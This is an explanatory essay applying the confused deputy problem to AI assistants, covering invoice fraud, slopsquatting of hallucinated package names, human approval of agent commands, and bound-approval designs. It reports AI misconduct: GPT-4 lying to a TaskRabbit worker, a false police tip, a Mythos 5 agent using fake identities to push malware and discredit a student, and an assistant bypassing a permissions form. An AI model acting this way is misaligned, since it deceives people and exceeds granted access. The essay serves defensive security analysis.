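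The AI might instead give the right account but the wrong amount. It writes 48,400 euros where the invoice has 8,400, and the larger sum is still within the clerk's limit. This corresponds to the program that copies the adversary's value to a protected location. A reference to the supplier's account doesn't help, because it identifies only where the money goes, and the amount is plain data that the AI can set to any value.

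The company could put a ceiling on the reference, so that it authorizes payment only up to the sum on the purchase order. The inflated payment would then fail. But the protection would come from the purchasing officer who entered the sum, not from any limit on what the AI can write. A ceiling also works badly when nobody knows the sum beforehand, because one high enough for the most expensive emergency plumbing job would let many wrong figures through on an ordinary job.

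Or the AI might give the wrong verdict. The order exists, and the account and the amount match it, but the paper that was ordered never arrived. The AI writes "this invoice is genuine", and the clerk pays. This case corresponds to the program that branches on the adversary's flag.

No capability can stop this, because the clerk holds a valid reference to the right account with the right ceiling, and paying genuine invoices is her job. The AI contributes one word, and it needs no access to anything to write it. It can also do harm by writing "this invoice is forged" about an honest bill, because the supplier then goes unpaid and there is no payment for the rules to block.

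In a program, full provenance tracking would catch the wrong verdict, but the clerk's beliefs aren't labeled with their sources. The company could imitate this tracking by requiring her to see a delivery receipt from the warehouse before she pays, instead of relying on the AI's word alone. The rule protects the company only if the receipt reaches her by a route that the AI doesn't control. A summary of the receipt written by the same AI would be no more reliable than its verdict.

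A company that buys an AI to judge invoices wants the AI's verdicts to affect payments, so somebody has to endorse that influence, as the programmer endorsed the compiler's billing command. If the company tells the clerk to pay whatever the AI approves, a clerk who pays a bad invoice on its approval is following policy, and whoever wrote the policy is responsible for the mistake. If the company tells her to use the AI "for information", nobody has decided which of its statements she may act on.

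### Software packages that don't exist

The wrong account number has a well-documented counterpart in programming. Developers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The command "pip install" followed by a name fetches whatever package PyPI holds under that name. Installing a package can run its author's code on the developer's machine, with access to the developer's files and passwords. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

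Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Trying to install one normally produces only an error message. But an outsider can ask the same model similar questions to find out which names it invents, register one of them and upload malicious code under it. A developer who later follows the same recommendation installs that code. The outsider never contacts the developer or tampers with the model.

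The assistant supplies the package name, and the developer has permission to install the package. In the Tymshare case, the name (SYSX)BILL already referred to the billing file, but a package name invented by the assistant refers to nothing until an outsider publishes a package under it.

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the problem in 2023. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado noticed models repeatedly telling people to run "pip install huggingface-cli", which used the wrong package name. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. This shows that an invented name can attract traffic, though not how many of the downloads came from developers following an AI's advice. The attack got the name slopsquatting in April 2025. Nesbitt (2025) recalls in *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion*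 that Seth Larson suggested the word in a conversation about how a registry's log of failed requests could reveal the names most worth registering.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first systematic measurement. They gave 16 models two sets of programming requests, one drawn from popular Stack Overflow questions and the other written by a language model from the descriptions of widely used packages. They collected 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript.

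Code doesn't reliably show which packages it needs, so the researchers collected package names in three ways. They looked for install commands in the answers, showed each model its own code and asked what packages it required, and asked the model which packages the original request would need. They then compared every name with the packages listed on PyPI and npm in January 2024. If an outsider had already registered an invented name, they would have counted it as real, so the true rate of invented names may be higher than the one they found.

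Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the openly available models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

An attacker also needs to predict which names the model will invent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the requests and never came back for 39%. Many invented names therefore recur reliably enough for an attacker to collect them in advance.

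No developers took part in this experiment. Spracklen and colleagues assume that the target trusts the model and installs what it recommends without enough checking. The rates measure how often the model makes bad requests, not how often the deputy complies.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same requests to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked the package names against the live registries twice, using two methods. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all their answers contained at least one invented name. The openly available model was no longer an outlier. By these figures, the newer models are about as good as the best of 2024. The comparison is loose, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, while the earlier team also asked the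 models directly.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a person who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' assistants. The registries block some of these names, so outsiders can't register all 104. Churilov, an independent researcher, reported 127 shared names in his first version and has since revised his figures downwards. Part of the correction was for names that weren't errors, because a Python package and the module it contains can have different names.

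Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models relevant reference material reduced this to 11.5%.

Outsiders have begun to register these names, though rarely. Churilov found that in about six months somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names his models invented. One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm removed. He could not tell attackers from researchers reserving names to keep them safe. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware. His list of shared names was accidentally public during those six months. He detected no resulting rise in registrations, but the sample was so small that he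 could only have detected a large one.

Sometimes AI agents act on an invented package name without a person in between. According to Aikido's *Slopsquatting AI package hallucination attacks*, the company's researcher Charlie Eriksen registered one such name, react-codeshift, in January 2026. Nobody had planted the name, and a model had apparently created it by blending two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, then spread until real agents were trying to run it.

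Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists before installing it is no defence, because the attacker starts by creating it. The remedy for the clerk's account numbers would work better. A company can let its developers install only from a collection it maintains, so that an invented name installs nothing even after someone has registered it publicly. Whoever decides what enters the collection can still take bad advice. The company can also run new packages in an account that can't read the developer's passwords, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent the mistake.

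### Confused, or merely persuaded?

Many security specialists would call the thief's email to the accounts department social engineering, which means deceiving a person instead of breaking into a machine. They could fairly ask what the term "confused deputy" adds. Rajani and colleagues write that the deputy is "confused" because it thinks it is acting on its own authority when it is really acting on an attacker's. The clerk isn't confused in this sense, because she knows whose login she used and whose money she spent. She has a false belief about an account number, which she got from a source she trusted.

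In the exchange that Karp began, Mark Miller wrote that the attack, despite its name, "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". Tymshare's compiler had no beliefs that could be wrong. It used a privilege on a file that someone else had chosen, and the clerk does the same with the account number.

A more awkward difference is that Hardy's compiler had two sets of permissions to mix up, while the clerk has only her own, because the AI gives her none. But the forged web request also involves only one set, Alice's, and specialists have classed it as a confused deputy problem for years.

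The term "confused deputy" doesn't cover everything an AI might persuade a person to do. Douglas Crockford gave the example of a miscreant who asks a deputy for its private key and gets the answer "Ok". Karp replied that this is not a confused deputy, because by his definition a confused deputy uses its own permissions on a resource that somebody else designates. A clerk who gives the AI her banking password is like the deputy in Crockford's example, because she has handed over the privilege itself. Wikipedia editors had a similar argument in 2014 on *Talk:Confused deputy problem*. One of them objected to an example about confidence tricks, since a swindler who wants the victim's own money doesn't depend on the victim having any particular authority. The clerk, by contrast, has authority over her employer's money.

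By Karp's definition, the wrong account number and the invented package are confused deputy problems. The wrong verdict and the wrong amount are bad advice, because the AI doesn't designate a resource in either case. Rajani and colleagues' definition covers all four. Capabilities stop roughly the cases that fit Karp's definition, since both depend on who designates the resource. Calling the clerk who acts on the wrong verdict a confused deputy is defensible, but it doesn't provide a remedy.

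### Does the AI have to want something?

It may seem odd to describe honest errors with a term from computer security, since an attack normally involves someone who intends harm. An AI that misreads an invoice isn't trying to rob anyone, and a model that invents a package name gains nothing from the malware somebody later publishes under that name.

However, neither Hardy's story nor Rajani and colleagues' test depends on the deputy or the requester having bad intentions. If a mistaken requester and a hostile one send the same request to the same deputy, they get the same result.

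An AI that makes a mistake, one that an attacker has manipulated and one with its own bad aims don't send the same requests equally often, and here the objection has some force. If the AI garbles an account number by accident, the number probably won't match any account and the payment will fail. If the AI reads the number in a thief's email, it will belong to a working account that the thief controls. An AI that was itself trying to divert money could also choose the moment and wording most likely to get past the clerk. Invented software packages are somewhere in between, because the model invents them by accident but repeats its errors, so an outsider can exploit them. Limiting which accounts the clerk can pay works against all of these. Watching for odd requests works best against accidents, because nobody has designed them to look normal.

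### The rights that come with a job

Much of the authority that people have at work is ambient, like the compiler's. The clerk's login covers every supplier. When she presses "pay", the bank receives an instruction from an authorised person. She knows whether she acted on a purchase order, her manager's word or a paragraph from the AI, but the payment form has no field for recording this. The developer is worse off, since a package installed for one small job may be able to use everything the developer has access to.

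In the same exchange, Miller gave a rule of thumb that a deputy is probably safe if it does not engage in rights amplification. Rights amplification means, roughly, that the deputy combines its own rights with what the requester supplies to produce a power the requester didn't have. The clerk is useful to an AI without bank access only because she can do what it can't, so all of her usefulness comes from amplification.

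The argument in *Capability Myths Demolished* proves a deputy safe only if everything it is asked to act on arrives as a capability. Miller acknowledged that many normal deputies don't meet this condition. Most of them still aren't vulnerable, though the argument can't prove it. The clerk may likewise be perfectly reliable, and the analogy shows only that the arrangement of permissions doesn't guarantee it.

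### A deputy that can refuse

A clerk who gets a payment request from an AI knows what payments are for and can refuse, whereas the compiler ran without any information about what the billing file was for. She can call the supplier on the number in last year's contract or ask the warehouse whether the order arrived. She can also notice that something is wrong in a case nobody foresaw, which a file-name check can't do because it covers only the cases its programmer anticipated.

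Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) treats human discretion as an unwritten part of the security system. In its account of the Instagram takeovers, a support worker would have become suspicious and refused when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. On this view, replacing the person with an AI creates the confused deputy, and putting a person back between the AI and the privilege removes it. It would then be wrong to call that person a confused deputy, because they are the safeguard.

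This is a real difference between a clerk and a compiler. But the support worker in that account is imaginary, so the account is no evidence that a real one would have noticed. It also assumes that the worker sees the suspicious thing directly, while our clerk sees what the AI tells her. If she reads only "supplier has changed banks, new details below, invoice genuine", knowing the purpose of payments doesn't help, because the message fits that purpose. Her ability to refuse helps only when she has evidence that didn't come through the AI, and enough time and reason to look at it.

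The developer has the same limit. Even someone who knows that malicious packages exist can open an invented package's page and find a plausible description written by the attacker. To refuse the package, the developer would have to ask who published it and why no other project uses it.

A company that relies on the clerk to refuse bad requests is relying on what Miller and Shapiro call a behavioural bound. The permissions alone let the AI cause any payment of up to 50,000 euros to anyone the clerk can pay. Any tighter limit depends on how often she checks and whether her checks catch the requests she should refuse.

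## How well do people check what an AI asks of them?

Evidence about how often a person in the clerk's position catches a bad request comes from developers approving an agent's commands, doctors weighing a suggested diagnosis, members of the public deciding whether to donate, and strangers whom an AI system contacted during a test.

### Clicking "yes" to a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It lets the language model Claude read and edit a developer's files and run commands on the developer's computer. In manual mode, the program prompts the developer for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. If the developer approves, the command that the model requested runs with the developer's own permissions.

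Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about a replacement for Claude Code's permission prompts, reports that users accept 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company suspects that many people click without reading, which it calls approval fatigue, but a high acceptance rate by itself proves very little about that.

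Suppose a fraction d of an agent's requests is dangerous. A developer refuses a share c of the dangerous requests. She also refuses a share f of the harmless ones, perhaps because she would rather do the job another way. The share she accepts is then

A = 1 − [c·d + f·(1 − d)]

The quantity that matters for safety is c, and when d is small, A hardly depends on it. Take 1,000 requests with one dangerous command among them:

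| Developer | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous request | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, refuses only danger | 0 | refused | 99.9% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | approved | 100% |
| Refuses what she dislikes, spots the danger | 29 | refused | 97.0% |
| Refuses what she dislikes, misses the danger | 30 | approved | 97.0% |

The last two developers have the same acceptance rate, but only one is safe. The most careful developer in the table has a higher acceptance rate than the average Claude Code user. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but gives no figure for d.

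Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run something. So people do refuse when the agent asks about something they care about. But a developer can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as preferring a different design, and may then approve every command that follows without checking it.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more telling. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. By the company's count, 5% had a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. Such rules resemble the license that Tymshare gave its compiler, since they apply to whatever the agent runs.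 About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Some of these people may be working on a disposable machine where nothing can go badly wrong, so even these figures may include sensible choices as well as careless ones.

Measuring c directly requires planting a dangerous request and counting how many people refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

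This is the most direct of the four measurements, but it has weaknesses. The testers had less reason to read carefully than developers working on their own code, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in finding that people catch few dangerous commands. It published the result while announcing that an automatic check would replace the prompts by default, and it reports that teams using the check complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Still, even if real developers caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would miss nearly half of them.

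Testers also refused fewer of the planted commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got that far, so the 5% may come from only a few people. If the pattern is real, each harmless request makes the next dangerous one more likely to be approved, and an AI that waits until late in a session to make a dangerous request will succeed more often than one that makes such requests by mistake at random times.

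The automatic check did much better on the same commands, blocking 937 of the 1,053 (89%). It is a classifier, a second language model that reviews each action before it happens and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved and let through only 6 that the tester had refused.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Its designers removed everything the agent had written about those commands so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier did worse when they put back the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier actions. They suspect that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. This bears on human checkers too, because a developer asked to approve a command has often just read the agent's own account of why it is needed.

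The classifier is an imperfect benchmark for human reviewers. On a harder set of 52 real actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as consent. Some of the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused, so people at work do catch some of them. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is somewhat at odds with the 13.6% figure, but a person who reviews three commands a day on a system she is responsible for is in a different position from a tester at the fiftieth prompt.

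Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions flagged by its safety monitoring, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because developers chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a language model graded the harm.

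### Doctors and wrong advice

Long before language models, psychologists used the term automation bias for following a machine's advice without checking it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military attributed the effect to how people divide their limited attention. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of decision software, mostly for hospitals, and found that people adopted its wrong judgments. Unlike those older systems, language models give their advice with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible.

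Medicine suits experiments on this question because researchers can know the right answer to a case. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases both unaided and with a language model's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the model's help.

The average does not show how the physicians responded to incorrect advice. The model cited sources for its answers, and the physicians marked whether each source supported the answer. When they found at least one supporting source, they followed correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% when they found none, but their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%.

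The study did not assign good or bad citations at random, so the fall from 92% to 35% may not be entirely due to the citations. A physician who already leans towards the model's answer may be readier to judge that a source supports it. The number of cases in which the model was wrong and the physician had been right must also be far smaller than 736. Even so, the finding is uncomfortable, because careful people check the source, but here the model chose it. A genuine article can support a wrong answer if, say, it concerns a different kind of patient. A developer who looks up an invented package and reads the attacker's description of it has the same problem.

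Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, resisted wrong AI answers much better in a trial of an AI model for lung samples. In this randomised crossover trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), each participant worked both with and without the AI, in random order. Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 observations (0.6%). In 12 of these (0.2% of all observations), the pathologist's error met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

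These percentages are small partly because the model was seldom wrong. It displayed an incorrect prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the 12 harmful adoptions are one in ten of those. One in ten is the more useful figure for the confused deputy problem. A clerk using an accurate AI will see few accidental errors, but if a thief has arranged for the AI to be wrong about a particular invoice, the outcome depends on how she responds to wrong advice.

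One in ten is far better than the result for physicians given cited advice, who gave way about two times in three. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the 120 wrong predictions include some on which the pathologist might have been wrong without any AI. A plausible reason for the gap is that a pathologist can look at the tissue and disagree with the AI based on what she sees, while the physicians checked the model's answer partly against material the model had supplied.

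Showing people the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help them catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on medical second opinions from language models, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they received systematically biased AI recommendations. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

*AI Consilium* (2026) also summarises trials that test people's judgement of AI advice less directly. A doctor who could reliably tell good advice from bad would do better with an AI than the AI does alone, because she would keep its right answers and correct its wrong ones. In one randomised trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In another, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than doctors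 without it, and they did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but again they were not automatically better than the AI alone.

The comparison with doctors may overstate how well the clerk would check an AI's request. A doctor can often work out the answer without help, but the clerk can't deduce a supplier's bank account from expertise. However, she can confirm the account with one phone call to a number she already has, which is easier than confirming most diagnoses.

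### AI against professional persuaders

In all of this research, the AI gave advice or made a request without being told to persuade anyone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people when that is its aim. In four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships.

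The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, which measured donations, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give money to Save the Children.

The threefold figure does not show that an AI could talk an employee into misusing her access three times as easily as a con artist could. A donor gives her own money to a well-known charity, breaks no rule and can feel good about it afterwards, whereas an employee who misuses access handles someone else's money, can lose her job and usually has colleagues to ask. The figure also compares two persuaders and does not measure how many people would refuse both. It comes from written conversation, where a canvasser cannot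 use voice or facial expressions.

The donation result transfers better if the request doesn't look like misuse. The clerk who pays the thief's account believes that she is doing her job, so the AI doesn't have to overcome her conscience, only make the payment look like the others. Most of the differences between donating and misusing access then disappear. Her company's routine for changed bank details may still stop the payment, but a persuasive message can give her a reason to skip it, such as that the supplier is about to stop deliveries or that her manager has already agreed.

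Hackenburg and colleagues also have evidence that the AI's advantage came largely from how quickly it could put large amounts of information into the conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. That much information is also harder to check. A clerk who gets a dozen plausible details about an invoice in a few seconds might look up two of them. If both are right, she will probably believe the rest, though all twelve came from the same source and the account number may be false.

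This matters only for an AI that is trying to persuade. An assistant that has merely misread an email won't campaign for its mistake.

### When an AI system asked strangers for something

Real cases are few and less controlled than experiments, but the people asked did not know they were part of a test. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known early case. With a researcher's help, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The worker had asked the right question but had no way to get an answer except from the requester.

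On the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police an entirely false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", named the street given on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

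Nobody had told the model to deceive the police. It was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out filling in forms. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that, in Anthropic's view, the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The page didn't describe a suspect, so there was no description for anyone to match.

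An officer who knew the case might have noticed that, but the tip went to spam, for reasons officials haven't explained, and never reached the investigators. The incident therefore offers no evidence about how well detectives check. It does illustrate how an AI system with no permissions can make a request of people who have the power to question and investigate others, since public forms exist to let strangers do this.

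The police also had no way of knowing what had written to them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the department on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the cases found so far as having had minimal real-world impact.

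A week after the false tip, an AI agent did pressure a human reviewer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

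In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change there, but only a project's maintainers can accept it, so the agent needed one of them to let the code in. It looked up the maintainers and pressed one to approve the change, using several identities it had invented. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

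Someone else, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, raised the alarm, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. He warned the maintainer that the proposal contained a program for installing malware. The agent then used a separate fake account to discredit him. Replies from two accounts made him begin to doubt himself, but he tested the code and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request.

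The student almost gave way because two accounts that disagreed with him looked like two independent opinions, and he couldn't see that both came from one agent. Running the code settled the matter, because its behaviour didn't depend on what the agent said about it.

The agents also sent people messages and files through an online file-transfer service, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. AISI reports that these attempts also failed. It reviewed all the runs, first with automated scanning and then by hand, so it would probably have found a successful attempt. The same can't be assumed when incidents become known only because somebody noticed them.

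Several features of the test made this behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but it misbehaved even in runs where it had what it needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. These people were open-source maintainers, who were unusually well prepared because they expect code from strangers and know that some of it may be hostile. Even so, AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

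## Can an approval be limited to exactly what the person was shown?

The maintainer who rejected the rogue agent's code was deciding about one visible change to one project. Most approvals are broader. A developer who clicks "don't ask again", for example, agrees to actions that nobody has proposed yet. With capabilities, an approval could instead identify one action and permit only that one.

### Choosing a file grants access to it

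Desktop software could limit an approval in this way long before AI agents. Some capability desktops use a trusted program called a powerbox, which lets a program such as Solitaire save a game without being able to read the player's other files. Solitaire starts with access to its own program files but not to her documents. When she clicks "Save", the powerbox, which can reach all her files, shows the usual file dialog and gives Solitaire access only to the file she picks. She had to pick a file anyway, so the security decision takes no extra effort. The Unix shell does much the same for cat when a user redirects a file to it.

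*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to cameras, location, the clipboard and text messages. An application that needs to take photos leaves room in its window for a camera button, which a trusted part of the system draws. When the user presses the button, the system takes a picture and hands it to the application. The application never controls the camera, so it can't take another picture later, when the phone is pointing somewhere else.

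Pressing the button counts as consent only if the user saw it and pressed it themselves. The kernel therefore activates a button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, which defeats clickjacking that relies on transparent frames or last-instant switches. It also accepts clicks only from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen, so an application can't press its own button.

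Some programs need access for longer than a single click, so the design also allows grants for a session (such as recording a video), on a schedule, or permanently. To find out how often programs need permanent access, Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android applications in November 2011, when Android gave an application permanent access to everything it requested at installation. They found that 91 needed access only in direct response to something the user did, and by their count only five needed permanent access. Those applications are old, and an agent that works through a list of errands overnight fits the pattern much less well.

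### When the AI does the choosing

The powerbox works because the person supplies the information in the click. She wants to save Tuesday's game, finds the right file and selects it.

Suppose instead that an assistant displays "Save to budget.xlsx?" with yes and no buttons. Her click looks the same, but the AI has picked the file. The permission and the file name now come from different parties, a separation that capabilities were meant to end. Her yes shows only that she didn't object. Roesner and colleagues had already criticised such prompts, because a question about something the user already wants looks unnecessary and teaches her to ignore the next one.

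Their own buttons have a milder form of the weakness. They concede that a dishonest game could use genuine location buttons as the circles in tic-tac-toe, so the player would press one for a reason the game had given her. An AI that can write paragraphs has many more ways to give someone a reason to press a button.

Sometimes a designer can leave the choice to the user, as when an agent that needs a document opens a file dialog with nothing selected and lets her pick. This works when she already knows what to choose, but not when the agent's job is to find the document or to make many small choices she wants to delegate. In those cases, the AI has to propose something first, and the designer can control only how much her approval permits.

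### One code for one amount and one payee

European payment law deals with the same problem in online banking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for checking a payer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

Making an approval code single-use isn't enough to limit it to what the person was shown. Suppose Alice wants to pay a plumber 300 euros, and malicious software on her computer changes the payment to 3,000 euros for a thief. If the code proves only that Alice is present, the bank receives a genuine, unused code with the altered payment and sends the money to the thief.

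The regulation closes this gap with a requirement called dynamic linking. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes the code invalid. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) leave the technology open, mentioning one-time passwords and digital signatures as options. One way to do it is to compute the code from the payment itself:

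code = F(key, amount, payee, serial number)

The approval code is the output of F, a function that nobody can compute without the secret key. When Alice sees "300 euros, plumber" and agrees, her code is computed from those values. If a thief changes the payment to 3,000 euros and a different account, the bank computes F for the new values, gets a different code and refuses the payment. The serial number prevents anyone from reusing the code. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the code doesn't have to be computed on the payer's own device.

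None of this helps if Alice's screen shows the wrong payment. If malicious software displays the plumber's 300 euros while the code covers the thief's 3,000, the code will match and the bank will pay. So the regulation also requires payment companies to protect the information the payer sees, from when the code is generated until it is used.

A linked code permits less than an ordinary capability to pay a supplier, which fixes the account but not the amount. It is an example of a bound approval, meaning consent that is valid once and only for the exact action shown.

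The regulation also lets a payer approve a batch of payments with one code, if the code is specific to the total and to the listed payees. A batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the EBA. Software can compute a code over all of them, so any later change to the file invalidates the code. But hardly anyone will read them all, and the payer may know little more than the total.

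### Who writes the description?

Coding agents often ask for consent by displaying a summary that the agent wrote itself. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets four conditions for doing better:

- Trusted software outside the agent works out the display from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
- The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or what the action will destroy.
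- The agent can't draw over the display or answer in the person's place.
- Only the displayed action can run under that consent.

To meet the last condition, Weng's software computes a hash of the approved action and compares it with the hash of whatever the agent then tries to run. The hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anything in the action changes, and it serves the same purpose as the payment code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that approvers judged better from the actual action than from the agent's description, but that comparison tested 15 language models and no people.

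The requirement to show every important fact is much harder to meet for computer commands than for payments. Anyone can understand an amount and a payee, but a command may start a script that starts other programs, and what those programs do may depend on files that aren't named in the command. Weng accepts that no software can interpret everything, and requires the software to mark as uninspectable anything it can't interpret, instead of presenting it as safe.

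That rule leads to frequent approval requests. Weng ran a prototype on 28,798 example commands from a community catalogue of everyday usage. It would have prompted the user about 95.9% of them, and it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the tool was missing from its list of trusted tools. Weng then tried 1,330 documented ways of misusing ordinary tools. The prototype let 10.0% pass without a warning, in every case through a tool on the trusted list. A shorter list would catch more misuse but prompt the user even more often. Weng concludes that software which inspects only the commands can't avoid this trade-off.

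The 95.9% probably overstates the nuisance in daily work, since the catalogue covers 6,503 tools and most developers use a small fraction of them. The prototype analyses actions and compares hashes, but Weng did not build the protected display or the software that would force every action through the check, and assumes both exist.

### A yes that covers one request

Office requests are easier to display than commands. In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, the product leader Vivek Vuppala imagines an employee, Emily, who asks her company's AI assistant to get her view access to a customer's usage dashboard.

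1. The assistant searches a catalogue that lists only the dashboards Emily may know about. If two match, it asks her to choose.
2. It shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms.
3. The system records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for view access.
4. The request system compares the assistant's submission with this record and accepts it once. If nobody uses the permission, it expires.
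5. A designated approver decides whether Emily gets access.
6. A separate service makes the change. It reads the details from the record, not from anything the assistant writes, and checks that Emily is still eligible.

Asking for a different dashboard, or for more than view access, requires a new confirmation. The record created at step 3 is much like a capability, since it identifies one action and permits it, and the assistant can't create one alone. If the assistant can press the confirm button, however, it can create the record without the person, so for riskier requests Vuppala recommends requiring something the assistant can't supply, such as a passkey on Emily's phone or a biometric check. Unlike most capabilities, the record can be used only once. If the network loses the reply and the assistant resubmits the request, the system returns the original tracking number and doesn't create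 a second request.

Vuppala took the idea from a test of a real assistant. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form and within seconds tried to change the permissions itself, though nobody was attacking it. In Emily's story the application refuses, because the assistant's own connection can only look up permissions and the service at step 6 holds the credential for changing them. So binding an approval to what the person was shown limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to act.

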